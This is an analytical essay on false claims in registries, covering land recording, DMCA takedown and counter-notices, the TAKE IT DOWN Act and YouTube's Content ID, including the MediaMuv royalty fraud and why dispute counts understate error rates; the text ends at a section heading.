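# False claims and capture in registries, and what registries of AI models, chips and incidents inherit

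## How registries work and why false claims pay

A registry is an organised record of claims or facts that other people rely on, together with the body that keeps it. Examples include land registers, company registers, patent and trademark offices, the databases behind internet domain names, and the newer lists of AI models, advanced chips and AI incidents. A filer is anyone who submits an entry, claim, notice or report to a registry. Verification is any check of who the filer is or whether the entry is true, before or after the entry takes effect.

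Many registries record what filers tell them with very little checking, and the entries affect people who had no part in making them. For example, a website may remove a video because someone claimed the copyright in it, or a shopkeeper may find that a stranger holds the trademark on the shop's name.

Registries give strangers something to rely on when they deal with each other. In *Registries* (2014), the economist Benito Arruñada takes the sale of land as the standard case. A buyer who has never met the seller cannot tell whether the seller owns the plot or has already mortgaged it, since a private contract leaves no visible trace. A public record solves this only if judges trust it enough to decide disputes by it, so Arruñada treats judges, not filers, as the key users of a registry. There is some experimental evidence that records matter to outsiders. *Insider collusion as a threat to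 property rights* (Arruñada, Fabbri and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in rural Benin in which potential investors from the cities feared collusion among villagers more, and invested less, when a close-knit village had no formal land records. Formal records raised the investors' confidence but did not remove the fear.

### One entry, four stages

Suppose a man who does not own a field draws up a deed selling it to a friend and takes the deed to an American county recording office.

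The first stage is filing. The clerk checks that the deed meets formal requirements. If it does, the law obliges the office to accept it, whether or not the deed is legal, as Arruñada explains in *Property Enforcement as Organized Consent*. The person filing pays a small fee.

The field still belongs to its real owner, but the public record now holds a dated document against it, and any buyer or lender who searches the record will find two people with a claim. Lawyers call this a cloud on the title. The buyer may walk away, offer less, or insist that the owner clear the matter up first. This effect is practical, but other registry entries have an immediate legal effect. In Spain, for example, a company has no legal personality until it is in the Mercantile Registry (Gómez Gálligo, 2010).

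A challenge is a procedure that lets someone else contest an existing entry. In this case the owner would bring a "quiet title" suit, in which a court settles who owns the land. But the owner has to learn of the deed first, and people may know little about filings that affect their rights.

The last stage is the penalty. If the owner wins, the friend loses any claim to the field. The man who forged the deed suffers anything more only if a prosecutor takes up the case, or if a victim sues and he has money to pay. Because a false entry takes effect before anyone challenges it, it can serve its purpose in the meantime even if a court later strikes it out.

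### Recording a document and certifying a right

The same deed would probably fail in England, Germany or Spain. There a registrar compares each new deed with the rights already on the register, and enters it only if it harms no one else's right or if the people it harms have agreed. The American office records a document, while the Spanish one certifies a right. (Arruñada's own words for the two systems are recording and registration.)

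In recording systems, such as those of France and most of the United States, recording a deed affects its legal priority. Courts rank competing claims by the date of recording, not the date of the contract. If an owner sells one plot twice, a second buyer who acted in good faith and records first will usually win. So buyers have a strong reason to file quickly. But the office does not judge whether the deed is valid, and Arruñada describes recorded titles as "mere claims rather than rights".

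The two systems also differ in who loses when an entry is wrong. Under recording, a buyer whose seller did not own the land loses it to the true owner, and can only seek money from the seller, the title examiner or an insurer. Under certification, a good-faith buyer who relied on the register keeps the land, and the true owner has to seek money from the seller and the register. A certifying registry therefore pays for its own mistakes, and owners and judges will abandon it if it makes many of them.

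Recording costs the office much less than certifying, but private firms then have to do the checking for each buyer. Their searches have no legal force, so the next buyer's firm examines the whole chain of past deeds again. The losses of American title insurers, which amounted to only 7.9 percent of revenue between 1980 and 1994, give some idea of the scale of this checking. Arruñada takes the figure to mean that insurers spend their effort finding and removing defects before a sale, and do rather little insuring in the ordinary sense. *The Choice of Titling System in Land* (Arruñada and Garoupa, 2005) models the choice between the two systems and finds certification more efficient once the expected losses it prevents make up for the higher cost of the first registration.

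Corrado Malberti (2013), in *The Different Dimensions of Recordation and Registration*, objected that the distinction probably leaves out important complexities of real public registers. This seems right, and it suggests asking of each part of an entry whether the office verified it, since an office may examine one item closely and copy down the next without checking it. The distinction applies well beyond land. In a reply under a later post by Malberti (2013), Arruñada wrote that his framework also covers registries of internet domains and intellectual property. Firms that sell domain names, for instance, are recorders in his sense because they hand out names first come, first served, without checking the applicant's right to them.

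### Claiming too much and reporting too little

How much a registry needs to check depends partly on what filers want from it. In a benefit registry, such as one for patents, trademarks or domain names, an entry gives the filer a right or an advantage, so filers are tempted to claim too much. In a duty registry, an entry exposes the filer to scrutiny or cost, so filers are tempted to report too little.

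Arruñada compares property registries with cadastres, the land lists that governments keep for taxation and planning. Most cadastres accept a person's claim to possess a piece of land without checking it, because the entry gives that person only obligations, such as tax, and few people would lie to take those on. A property registry grants rights, so it has to examine title and filing date.

That reasoning covers false claims of possession, but not omissions or understatements. Spain's cadastre relied on owners to declare their own wealth. In *The Dual Land Registry*, Carmona Pidal and Rosés (2026) describe how owners had strong incentives to understate it, and how the local elites who controlled the assessments had strong incentives to let them. Cadastral values stagnated while real land prices rose.

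The temptations to claim a right and to avoid a duty can also affect the same record. *One-Eyed State* (Sánchez-Talanquer, 2020) uses historical tax and cadastral records to study two attempts at land reform by Colombia's Liberal Party. Land registration rose disproportionately in Conservative municipalities where landholders felt threatened, because registration helped them defend their ownership. But tax revenue there lagged because the registered properties were undervalued.

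### The arithmetic of a false claim

A simple model shows when lying pays. It descends from the economics of crime, in which Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a benefit registry, a false claim pays when

pB > c + qF

where p is the chance that the claim stands, B is the gain if it does, c is the cost of filing, q is the chance of punishment and F is the size of the penalty.

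In an invented example, a false claim is worth $50, stands 99 times in 100, and costs $1 to file. One false filer in 200 is punished, with a penalty of $1,000. The expected gain is 0.99 × $50 = $49.50, and the expected cost is $1 + 0.005 × $1,000 = $6. The expected profit is $43.50 per claim, and someone who files a thousand such claims by computer can expect to make about $43,500.

The registry has four numbers it could try to change. Changing each one alone, this is how far it would have to move before the false claim stopped paying:

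| What the registry changes | Now | Needed to stop the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Filing cost (c) | $1 | about $45 |
| Penalty (F) | $1,000 | about $9,700 |
| Chance of punishment (q) | 0.5% | about 4.9% |
| Chance that the claim stands (p) | 99% | 12% |

It would be a mistake to rely heavily on raising the penalty, even though on paper it is the easiest term for a legislature to change. A filer with a false name or no assets will never pay $9,700, and q stays at zero if no one collects the penalty. Becker also reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to a change in the chance of conviction than to a change in the punishment. The model treats the two as interchangeable, so it may overstate the effect of large penalties that registries rarely impose.

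In a duty registry, hiding a fact pays when disclosure would cost the filer more than qF. With the same invented figures, qF is $5, so anyone who would lose more than $5 by reporting does better to stay silent. The filing cost is part of the cost of disclosure, so a higher fee or a longer form gives filers one more reason to leave something out, whereas in a benefit registry it would discourage false claims.

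### What honest filers pay

Raising the filing cost to $45 would stop the false claim in the example. It would also stop every honest filer whose claim is worth less than $45, because a flat fee is the same for true and false claims.

*Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) models this problem for people who claim shares of an estate too small to pay everyone. Supporting a false dollar of a claim costs at least as much as supporting a true one. Claimants report the truth exactly when supporting a true dollar costs no more than the least that an extra dollar of claim can bring in, and supporting a false dollar costs at least the most that it can bring in. Under the usual rule, which divides the estate in proportion to the claims, this requires that supporting a true dollar be free and that supporting a false one cost at least a dollar. Under the best rule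 for two claimants, supporting a true dollar can cost up to 50 cents, as long as supporting a false one costs at least 50 cents.

This theorem is about rational claimants in bankruptcy, so it applies to registries only by analogy. But its useful part is general. People stay truthful because a false claim costs them more than a true one, and a flat fee doesn't create that difference. Checks and penalties can create it, but they may also make honest proof more expensive, a possibility that Zumer and colleagues include in their model.

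Filing costs can fall most heavily on small owners, as they did in Spain, where a landowner had to pay a notary, a registrar and a transfer tax. On a plot worth 50 pesetas, these charges came to roughly 40 percent of the value in 1861 and over 60 percent by the 1930s, while on a plot worth 5,000 pesetas they stayed between 5 and 10 percent throughout. The charges were meant to fund the registry and raise revenue for the Treasury, not to deter fraud, but they burdened small owners just the same, and the smallholder regions of Galicia and Asturias stayed at the margins of the system.

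Carmona Pidal and Rosés see this as exclusion. Arruñada (2017), in *How to Make Land Titling More Rational*, is less troubled by fees that keep low-value plots out, because registering such land often costs more than it is worth. But he warns that the first round of titling gives powerful people a chance to grab land. If so, the owners whom a fee keeps out may have the most to lose from someone else's false claim. He also criticizes reformers who chase volume and make registries "speedy but useless".

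### Why a count of disputes is not an error rate

To set any of these numbers sensibly, a registry would need to know how many of its entries are false, but most of its evidence comes from challenges. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a registry holds 100,000 entries, others challenge 1,000 of them, and 600 of those turn out to be false. Its managers might report an error rate of 0.6 percent.

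That figure is a minimum. If false claims stand 99 times in 100, as in the example above, then 600 exposed claims imply 60,000 false ones, more than half the register. If they stand only 40 times in 100, the same 600 imply 1,000. Counting disputes is not enough to distinguish these two cases. People contest an entry only when they know about it, care enough and can afford to, so an uncontested entry may still be false.

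The solution is to check a random sample of entries, including ones that no one has contested. Random checks also raise q, so they deter false claims as well as measure them. Zumer and colleagues cite 1987 work by Border and Sobel that sets payments and audit probabilities together to stop people from under-reporting their wealth. In a duty registry, a random sample can't include entries that filers never made, so the registry also needs an outside source for comparison. In Spain's cadastre, for example, comparison with market prices revealed the stale values.

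### Capture

A registry whose entries are all true can still fail through capture, which happens when its rules or decisions come to serve some or all of those it records instead of the public it exists for. The attempted sale of the .org domain registry, discussed later, raised fears of capture.

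## Copyright takedown notices

In the United States, anyone who believes that a web page infringes their copyright can send the service that hosts it a takedown notice, asking it to remove the page. Like the invented false claim in the arithmetic above, a notice costs almost nothing to send and usually succeeds. The rules are in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 as a compromise between copyright owners and online services. Each service, rather than a government office, receives the notices, records the claims and acts on them, which puts companies like Google in the position of a registrar.

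### What a notice must contain

Copyright owners can sue a service over what its users post. Section 512 shields the service from damages if, among other conditions, it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access to it after receiving a valid notice. A service that refuses may have to pay if the material infringes, while one that removes lawful material in good faith owes the user nothing, as long as it follows the counter-notice procedure described below. A service that doubts a notice is therefore usually safer complying. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen services and notice senders, and found that services tend to err on the side of removal because no single user's post is worth risking the company for.

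The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* lists what a takedown notice must contain. The sender signs it, names the copyrighted work, identifies the allegedly infringing material and its location, and gives contact details. The sender also states that the information is accurate and that they believe in good faith that the use is unauthorized. But the sender swears under penalty of perjury only that they have authority to act for the owner of the right. The penalty therefore applies to a stranger who poses as the owner, but not to a real owner who complains about a lawful quotation.

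The service must promptly tell the user about a removal. The user can challenge it by sending a counter-notice, swearing to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The service forwards the counter-notice to the sender of the takedown notice and must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless that sender goes to court first.

| | Takedown notice | Counter-notice |
|---|---|---|
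| What the filer swears | Authority to act for the owner | Good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake |
| Personal details | Enough for the service to make contact | Name, address, phone number and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court |
| Time to take effect | "Expeditiously" | 10 to 14 business days |
| How the other side can stop it | Counter-notice | Lawsuit |

To file a counter-notice, a user must swear to a good-faith belief that the material was removed by mistake, while the sender of a takedown notice doesn't have to swear that the material infringes. Services told Urban and colleagues that the counter-notice procedure was impractical and that users seldom used it. A service's duty to restore material after a counter-notice covers only material that a user has stored with it, so a shop removed from Google's search results has no deadline by which it must be restored.

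### Why claims over false notices fail

Under Section 512(f), a person who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the damages and legal costs of anyone injured by the misrepresentation. The same rule applies to false counter-notices.

Most cases depend on the meaning of "knowingly". In Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America (2004), the federal appeals court for the western states held that good faith is subjective, so a sender who actually believes the claim acts in good faith, however unreasonable the belief. In Lenz v. Universal Music (2015), a case about a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, the same court added that senders must consider fair use before they send a notice, though not in a "searching or intensive" way. Fair use permits some copying without permission, for purposes such as criticism and commentary. Someone who sues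 over a false notice therefore has to prove subjective bad faith, which is hard because the best evidence is what the sender was thinking.

In *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls an imaginary interrogation he wrote after the Lenz decision. A lawyer asks the sender of a takedown notice what steps they took to consider fair use. The sender answers that they thought about it and decided it probably didn't apply, which more or less ends the case.

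A federal court in Massachusetts decided Channel 781 News v. Waltham Community Access Corporation in August 2026. Channel 781 is a group of volunteer journalists who post clips of city government meetings on YouTube, using footage that belongs to the local public-access station. In September 2023, days before a local election, the station sent YouTube three notices against fifteen clips. YouTube removed the clips and temporarily disabled the whole channel. A counter-notice would probably have come too late for the vote, since it takes at least ten business days to take effect.

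The station employee who sent the notices had read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use. He then targeted only clips that reproduced the station's footage without commentary. The judge held that this was enough, even though the analysis "may have been deficient", and that any wish to censor the journalists would not change the result. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represents Channel 781, calls this an alarmingly low bar and plans to appeal. The standard isn't entirely settled, since a few courts have accepted wilful blindness, a deliberate effort not to find out, as a form of knowledge.

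Two suits over counter-notices fared better in early 2026, though only at the stage where a court asks whether the allegations, if true, would make a case. Both concerned the same YouTube channel, Denver Metro Audits. In Cordova v. Huneault, the channel's owner complained that another channel had republished his videos and then used counter-notices to restore them. One defendant had posted a video on fair use that recommended using less than half of someone else's video. Cordova alleged that his footage made up 54, 62 and 81 percent of three of the defendants' videos, and that one defendant had demanded $9,000 from him. Goldman's *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive* comments that such facts are unlikely to recur, since defendants rarely explain in public the legal standard they are later judged by.

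In Executive Lens v. Rapkin, a lawyer sent counter-notices for 17 removed videos on behalf of a pseudonymous user, allegedly without watching them. The court let the claim proceed on the theory that the lawyer had deliberately avoided the facts. Goldman, in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?*, points out that copyright owners send huge numbers of automated notices without looking at the works, and that under Rossi their ignorance protects them. He asks whether the court loosened the standard because the false statement was in a counter-notice. That may be so, but courts sometimes let claims over takedown notices proceed too. An Oregon court did so in September 2026 in Peterson v. Berggren, which involved notices sent to the sales platforms Etsy and Shopify. Channel 781 had also survived this stage before it lost.

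Plaintiffs who sue over false takedown notices usually win clearly only when the sender confesses or does not appear in court. In Bungie v. Minor (2024), the games company Bungie had sent a notice against a fan's video that had been on YouTube for eight years. The fan retaliated by opening an account in the name of a Bungie employee and sending 96 notices against other fans' videos. He admitted this and did not contest the company's motion, so the court did not have to infer what he knew. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* (2024) treats the case as a probable one-off.

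The sums are often small, too. In January 2026 a magistrate judge in New York recommended awarding about $19,000, of the roughly $120,000 requested, to a record label whose song a singer had taken down. Only $360.63 of the recommended award was for lost streaming revenue. The singer never appeared in the case, and Goldman doubts that the label will collect. In March 2026 an Arizona court awarded $501,000 over false notices against a lucrative island in the game Fortnite, but that was also a default judgment. In the earlier model, F can be large on paper, but q is very low.

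### How many notices are questionable

Urban and colleagues tried to measure bad notices directly. They used Lumen, a public archive at Harvard University to which Google and a few other companies send copies of the notices they receive. They drew a random sample of more than 1,800 removal requests from the 108 million that Lumen archived between May and October 2013. (A single notice can contain hundreds of requests.) The researchers and a team of law students examined each request by hand, along with the page it targeted if they could still view it. Because the sample was random, it included requests that no one had ever contested.

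In about 4.2 percent of the sample, the targeted page plainly did not match the copyrighted work. One notice, for example, was meant to protect a song by the singer Usher but pointed to a film called *House of Usher*. Applied to all 108 million requests, this rate implies about 4.5 million mistakes. A broader 28.4 percent raised some substantive question, for instance because the sender had not identified the work clearly or because the use might have been fair. These requests deserved a second look, but not all of them were false.

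The team also sampled more than 1,700 requests to Google Image Search, most of them from individuals and small businesses. Of these requests, 70.2 percent raised substantive questions. One person sent more than half of the sample, none of it on proper copyright grounds, and without her requests the figure was 36.8 percent. In TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, Karaganis says that human senders do worse on average than software. He thinks the problem with automation is that it produces too many notices for anyone to review properly.

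Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that these numbers describe notices to Google, not takedown notices in general. That is correct, and Urban and colleagues make the same point. Google received 99.4 percent of the notices in their data, which leave out YouTube. Google also paid for part of the work, although the researchers state that it had no say in the methods or results. But several of the researchers' choices favoured the senders. In 26 percent of the main sample, the reviewers could not examine the targeted material, often because the page had gone, and they assumed the request was sound. Google also withholds from Lumen some of the notices it rejected. The true share of questionable requests to Google in 2013 was therefore probably higher than 28.4 percent.

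### Impersonators and back-dated articles

Comparing a notice with the page it targets will catch a mismatched film title but is less likely to catch a well-prepared fraud. In one method, someone who wants an article removed copies it, publishes the copy on another website with an earlier date, and then sends a notice accusing the original author of plagiarism. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) reports that Shreya Tewari, a research fellow at Lumen, found nearly 34,000 notices in the archive that appeared to use this trick. That number is a minimum because it includes only the notices she recognized.

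False takedown notices often target criticism. Masson, a law student in Toronto, describes a company that copied articles by a blogger critical of cryptocurrencies, and the resulting notices took down his entire blog. Someone also copied an article about a fake public relations firm by Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, in order to claim the copyright in it. The think tank's *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) blames Google for trusting complaints from companies that do not exist. People have also sent Google forged court orders. Harvard Law School's *Shine on* describes research by the law professor Eugene Volokh on about 700 court orders submitted to Google over four years. Nearly 200 were highly suspect, and Volokh confirmed 80 as forgeries.

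The largest case on record in this group is commercial. In November 2023 Google's *Complaint* (2023) accused two men in Vietnam of using at least 65 Google accounts to send fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, mostly those of rival T-shirt sellers. Google suspected them of targeting another half a million. According to Google, they posed as Amazon, Elon Musk and Taylor Swift, among others, and entered company names such as "TESTTT" and "this is funny game". Every notice included the statement under penalty of perjury. A YouTube account that Google linked to one of the men had posted a video explaining how to use fake complaints to reach the top of the search results in three minutes.

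The most expensive attack came before the 2022 holidays. Google alleged that notices against more than 35,000 pages cost one large retailer and its sellers over $5 million in revenue, and cost Google $2 million to $3 million. The defendants never appeared to contest this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), a default judgment, permanently bars them from sending false notices or opening Google accounts but awards no damages. It is hard to see what would stop the same people from starting again under new names, since they already used false names.

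There is little first-hand evidence that AI is making false takedown notices a worse problem. In August 2024 Lumen reported signs of a fraudulent campaign against articles about a Russian Olympic athlete, and described it as coordinated and "potentially automated". Even if the notices were automated, a language model need not have written them, because senders were already automating notices on a huge scale in 2013. A sender who gives a company name as "TESTTT" probably wouldn't gain much from better prose. AI might help more with the supporting material, such as a convincing fake news site to host the back-dated copy.

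### Five billion requests a year

TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search received more than five billion removal requests in 2025, or close to 10,000 web addresses a minute. Fifteen years earlier, it received about 250,000 requests a year. Link-Busters, a company that works for book publishers, sent more than 3.2 billion of the 2025 requests.

Google removed about 54 percent of the addresses from its results. Another 35 percent, over 1.7 billion, were not in its index. Google puts these on a blocklist to keep them out of future results, so a claim can take effect against a page before Google has read the page. About 8 percent repeated earlier requests. Google took no action on the remaining 3 percent.

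That 3 percent includes only the mistakes that Google noticed, so, like a count of disputes, it is not an error rate. TorrentFreak observes that Google is typically good at spotting bad requests against well-known sites such as Wikipedia or the *New York Times*. Small shops and personal blogs have less protection, and these are the sites that impersonators have targeted.

### The case that the system is too weak

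Copyright owners say they need to send billions of requests because a notice removes one address at a time and pirate sites reappear under new ones. The three domains that senders targeted most in 2025 all belonged to Anna's Archive, a search engine for unlicensed copies of books, and senders had flagged hundreds of millions of its addresses. The rightsholders Urban and colleagues interviewed called notices central to their work but were frustrated by how little the notices did against large-scale piracy.

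Copyright owners also have complaints about the law itself. Section 512 requires services to have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argues that courts have read this requirement so loosely that owners do not get what Congress promised them in return for the services' immunity. Counter-notices can also be false. In Global Brothers v. Golby (2025), a seller swore that Shopify had removed his advertisement for a survival book by mistake, although the copies were bootlegs. The publisher had to file a federal lawsuit to keep the advertisement down.

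I find this case fairly strong as far as piracy goes, and it limits the remedies available for false notices.

A charge of one cent per reported address would have cost Link-Busters about $32 million in 2025, even though TorrentFreak says the company has a good record for accuracy. Some large copyright owners have negotiated private agreements that go further than section 512, including filters such as YouTube's Content ID.

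### The Take It Down Act

In 2025, Congress extended the takedown model to intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including fakes made with AI. Under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request since May 19, 2026, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, enforces the rule and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation.

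According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the agency wrote to at least 15 large companies before the deadline and warned a dozen unnamed ones the day after. It also opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore them.

A request needs a signature, enough information to locate the image and a brief statement of good-faith belief, according to the National Law Review. Platforms have an even stronger incentive to remove material than they do under section 512. A platform that fails to remove an image in time risks the penalty, but under Title 47 of the U.S. Code it is not liable for removing a lawful one in good faith. The FTC's guidance for businesses mentions neither a counter-notice nor a penalty for false requests. Protection against false reports therefore seems to depend mostly on the requester's honesty and on whatever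 checking a platform can do in 48 hours.

There are good reasons to accept more wrongful removals under a law on intimate images than under copyright law. An intimate image can spread widely within days, and a victim should not have to go to court to keep it offline. A moderator can also see at a glance whether a picture is intimate, which should defeat the crudest attempts to use the law against news reports or political criticism, but consent is much harder to judge from the picture. The FTC encourages platforms to share digital fingerprints of removed images so that other platforms can block them. If those platforms block images without checking them, one false report could remove a lawful image from several platforms.

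## YouTube's Content ID

Most copyright claims on YouTube go through Content ID rather than takedown notices. In this private system, software finds copies of a work and applies the penalty the claimant chose in advance. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that these claims made up 99.48 percent of all copyright actions on the site that year, and that only 4,454 rightsholders made them. Content ID is a benefit registry because a claim usually redirects a video's advertising money to the claimant.

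### From reference file to claim

A rightsholder with access to Content ID, whom YouTube calls a partner, supplies a reference file, which is a copy of the song, film or programme. The partner also declares the countries where it owns the rights and picks a policy for matching videos. YouTube computes a digital fingerprint from the file and scans videos for matches. When the system finds a match, it claims the video and applies the policy at once.

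The policy can be to block the video, track its viewing figures, or monetize it by running advertisements and collecting the income. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, a video may earn money for a claimant in one country and be blocked in another, and several claimants can hold claims on different parts of it. Partners chose to monetize more than 90 percent of the claims they made in 2025. Content ID had paid them over $12 billion by the end of 2024.

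People rarely look at a video before it is claimed. According to YouTube, software made 99.63 percent of claims in the second half of 2023, and partners made the rest by hand.

### Disputes, appeals and escrow

An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can file a dispute, which goes to the claimant, not YouTube. The claimant has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim, which lapses if the claimant does nothing. If the claimant reinstates it, the uploader can appeal. The claimant then has seven days to release the claim, let it lapse or send a formal removal request under section 512. If a claimant has blocked the video, some uploaders can skip the dispute and appeal immediately.

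A formal removal puts a copyright strike on the uploader's channel, and YouTube closes a channel that collects three strikes within 90 days. The claimant can also schedule the removal for seven days later, which gives the uploader time to accept the claim. An uploader who persists can send a counter-notice, as after any other takedown.

Few uploaders get that far. YouTube published these totals for the second half of 2023:

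| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes that claimants rejected | 1,405,147 |
| Appeals, including 94,343 that skipped the dispute | 179,008 |
| Appeals that failed | 81,833 |
| Formal removals after a failed appeal | 13,486 |
| Counter-notices | 2,996 |

Uploaders gave up on 94 percent of the disputes that claimants rejected, even though 54 percent of appeals succeeded. Some of the uploaders who gave up must have had weak cases, so their appeals might not have succeeded as often.

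While the two sides dispute a claim on a video that both want to earn from, YouTube holds the advertising money in escrow. If the uploader disputes within five days of the claim, YouTube holds what the video earns from the day of the claim. If the uploader disputes later, it holds only what the video earns from the day of the dispute.

Suppose a video earns $10 a day, the uploader disputes a false claim after 60 days, and the claimant lets the dispute lapse 30 days later. The uploader receives the $300 earned during the dispute, and the claimant keeps the $600 from the first 60 days. So a dishonest partner can make money even if it never contests a dispute.

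### Right match, wrong owner

A Content ID match shows that two recordings are the same, but not who owns them. YouTube checks matches very carefully but mostly takes the partner's word on ownership. It describes itself as "not in a position" to decide who holds a copyright.

Content ID can correctly match a video to a reference file whose supplier doesn't own the material. A news channel once supplied a reference file that contained NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID claimed other channels' videos that used the footage, including NASA's own. The same thing happens when a talk show includes a clip from a film it doesn't own, or when a song uses a beat that other musicians have also licensed. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), even a video maker who has paid for music will trigger a claim, because Content ID treats whoever supplied the file as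 its only owner.

Content ID can also flag old recordings whose copyright has expired. TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* describes how Kaiser, a German music professor, posted a video with a recording first published in 1962 and therefore free to use in Germany. He received a claim in less than three minutes. To see whether this was a fluke, he opened a test account and uploaded more copyright-free music, and he received claims on works by Bartok, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner.

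YouTube has a team that looks for such reference files and asks the partner to cut the disputed segment, withdraw the file or request another review. If the partner doesn't answer, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim that came from it. This probably works best when a bad file matches many other people's videos, as the NASA footage did. If a song's real owner has never registered it, a false file for that song doesn't conflict with another partner's file.

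### The MediaMuv fraud

Webster Batista Fernandez, a bachata singer and video director, and Jose Teran, who owned a recording studio in Phoenix, built a business on such songs. In his *Plea Agreement* (2022) with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Arizona, Batista admits that in 2016 he noticed recordings online that nobody was collecting money for. He uploaded copies, claimed to own them and began to receive royalties.

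In early 2017 the two men set up a company, MediaMuv. Batista wrote to YouTube from a Hotmail address, under another person's name, saying that MediaMuv owned more than 50,000 songs and asking for access to the content management system that partners use to run Content ID. In April the company also signed a contract with AdRev, an approved intermediary that handles Content ID claims for owners without their own access. TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men for Running a $20 Million YouTube Content ID Scam* (2021) quotes the contract, in which MediaMuv called itself the "writer, author, publisher, copyright holder and creator" of the music.

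Batista and Teran hired more than five helpers to search YouTube for Latin music that no one had monetized. The helpers downloaded each song and made up a record label for it, and the pair then uploaded it as their own. In July 2017 they sent AdRev and YouTube emails from employees who did not exist and three forged contracts with artists' managers.

Accounts of their access differ. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* states that MediaMuv was not a direct member of the programme and worked only through the intermediary. But Batista's plea agreement, which is better evidence because he had to swear to its accuracy, describes contracts with both YouTube and AdRev. If he was right, the fraud got past YouTube's own screening too.

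YouTube and AdRev received early warnings about MediaMuv. Billboard's *How Did Two Unknown Latin Music Operators Make $23 Million From YouTube* (2022) describes a rights manager, under the pseudonym Gabriel, who represented several victims. In May 2017, the month AdRev started claiming for MediaMuv, he found a false claim and asked YouTube to investigate. He later found hundreds more. AdRev's managers promised to correct the ones he reported, called them clerical errors and kept MediaMuv as a client. In March 2018 AdRev's president told him that the company felt "pretty comfortable", given how much music MediaMuv handled. Meanwhile, MediaMuv kept changing the bank account that received its payments, and one account was in the name of Loris Cleaning.

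Rights managers usually keep 10 to 25 percent of what they collect, so they earn money from false claims as well as true ones. At 10 percent, AdRev would have made more than $2.3 million from MediaMuv. No one had accused AdRev or YouTube of wrongdoing when Billboard published its account, although a court filing mentioned a continuing investigation of AdRev.

In all, the men took $23,464,450, or about $470 for each of 50,000 songs. Many owners would not miss a sum like that, and some who lost far more didn't notice either. The manager of a group called Samuray told Billboard that the group had lost about $65,000 without knowing there was any money to collect.

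A grand jury indicted both men in November 2021, more than four years after Gabriel's first warning. Two weeks later AdRev paid another $285,344 into a MediaMuv account. Teran moved about $190,000 of stolen royalties out of the government's reach, according to *Second YouTube Fraudster Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* (2023). The court sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison in June 2023 and Batista to 46 months that August.

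The men must also pay $3,365,352.85 in restitution, about 14 percent of what they took. The money covers the roughly 800 artists who came forward. Many victims probably still don't know they lost anything.

### What the dispute figures can show

For as long as no one contested them, MediaMuv's claims looked like correct ones in YouTube's statistics. That matters for how to read the totals. In 2025 uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of 2,502,941,368 claims, or 0.51 percent, and won 67.42 percent of those disputes:

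12,840,608 × 0.6742 ≈ 8.66 million overturned claims

8.66 million ÷ 2,503 million ≈ 0.35 percent of all claims

Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube's Transparency Report (July 2023 – December 2023)*, a legal commentary, finds that similar figures for 2023 do not substantiate fears of over-blocking. That is true, but these figures, like any count of disputes, could not reveal much over-blocking even if it existed.

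An uploader might leave a wrong claim alone for several reasons. A claim on a home video that earns nothing does its maker very little harm. For people who make a living from their videos, a dispute draws the claimant's attention and may end in a strike. EFF describes how New York University's law school posted a video of a panel on musical similarity, with short extracts from the songs discussed, and received Content ID claims. The school's copyright experts were sure that the video was lawful, but they couldn't work out whether the school might lose its channel if it lost an appeal.

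Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023) interviewed creators for *We Learn Through Mistakes* and found that most censored or adjusted their work before posting it, partly because they felt unable to use the appeal process. The figures don't include videos that creators never post.

The outcome of a dispute is also weak evidence, because the claimant decides it. A rejected dispute shows only that the claimant stood by the claim. YouTube also counts a lapsed claim as a win for the uploader, though some of those claims may have been valid and a busy partner failed to defend them. So 0.35 percent is a lower bound only if most of the claims that partners dropped were wrong, which seems likely but is impossible to confirm from YouTube's figures.

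How far the true rate lies above the floor depends on how many wrong claims uploaders manage to overturn, and nobody knows that share:

| Share of wrong claims overturned | Wrong claims in 2025 | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.7 million | 0.35% |
| 50% | 17 million | 0.7% |
| 10% | 87 million | 3.5% |
| 2% | 433 million | 17% |

The last row is hard to believe, since so much of what Content ID catches is ordinary copying of hit songs and television. Uploaders contested 9.9 percent of the removals requested through YouTube's public web form, which anyone can use. They contested Content ID claims less often, which suggests that those claims are sounder on average. Some of the difference must also come from the stakes, because losing a video hurts more than losing its advertising money.

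### An audit with known answers

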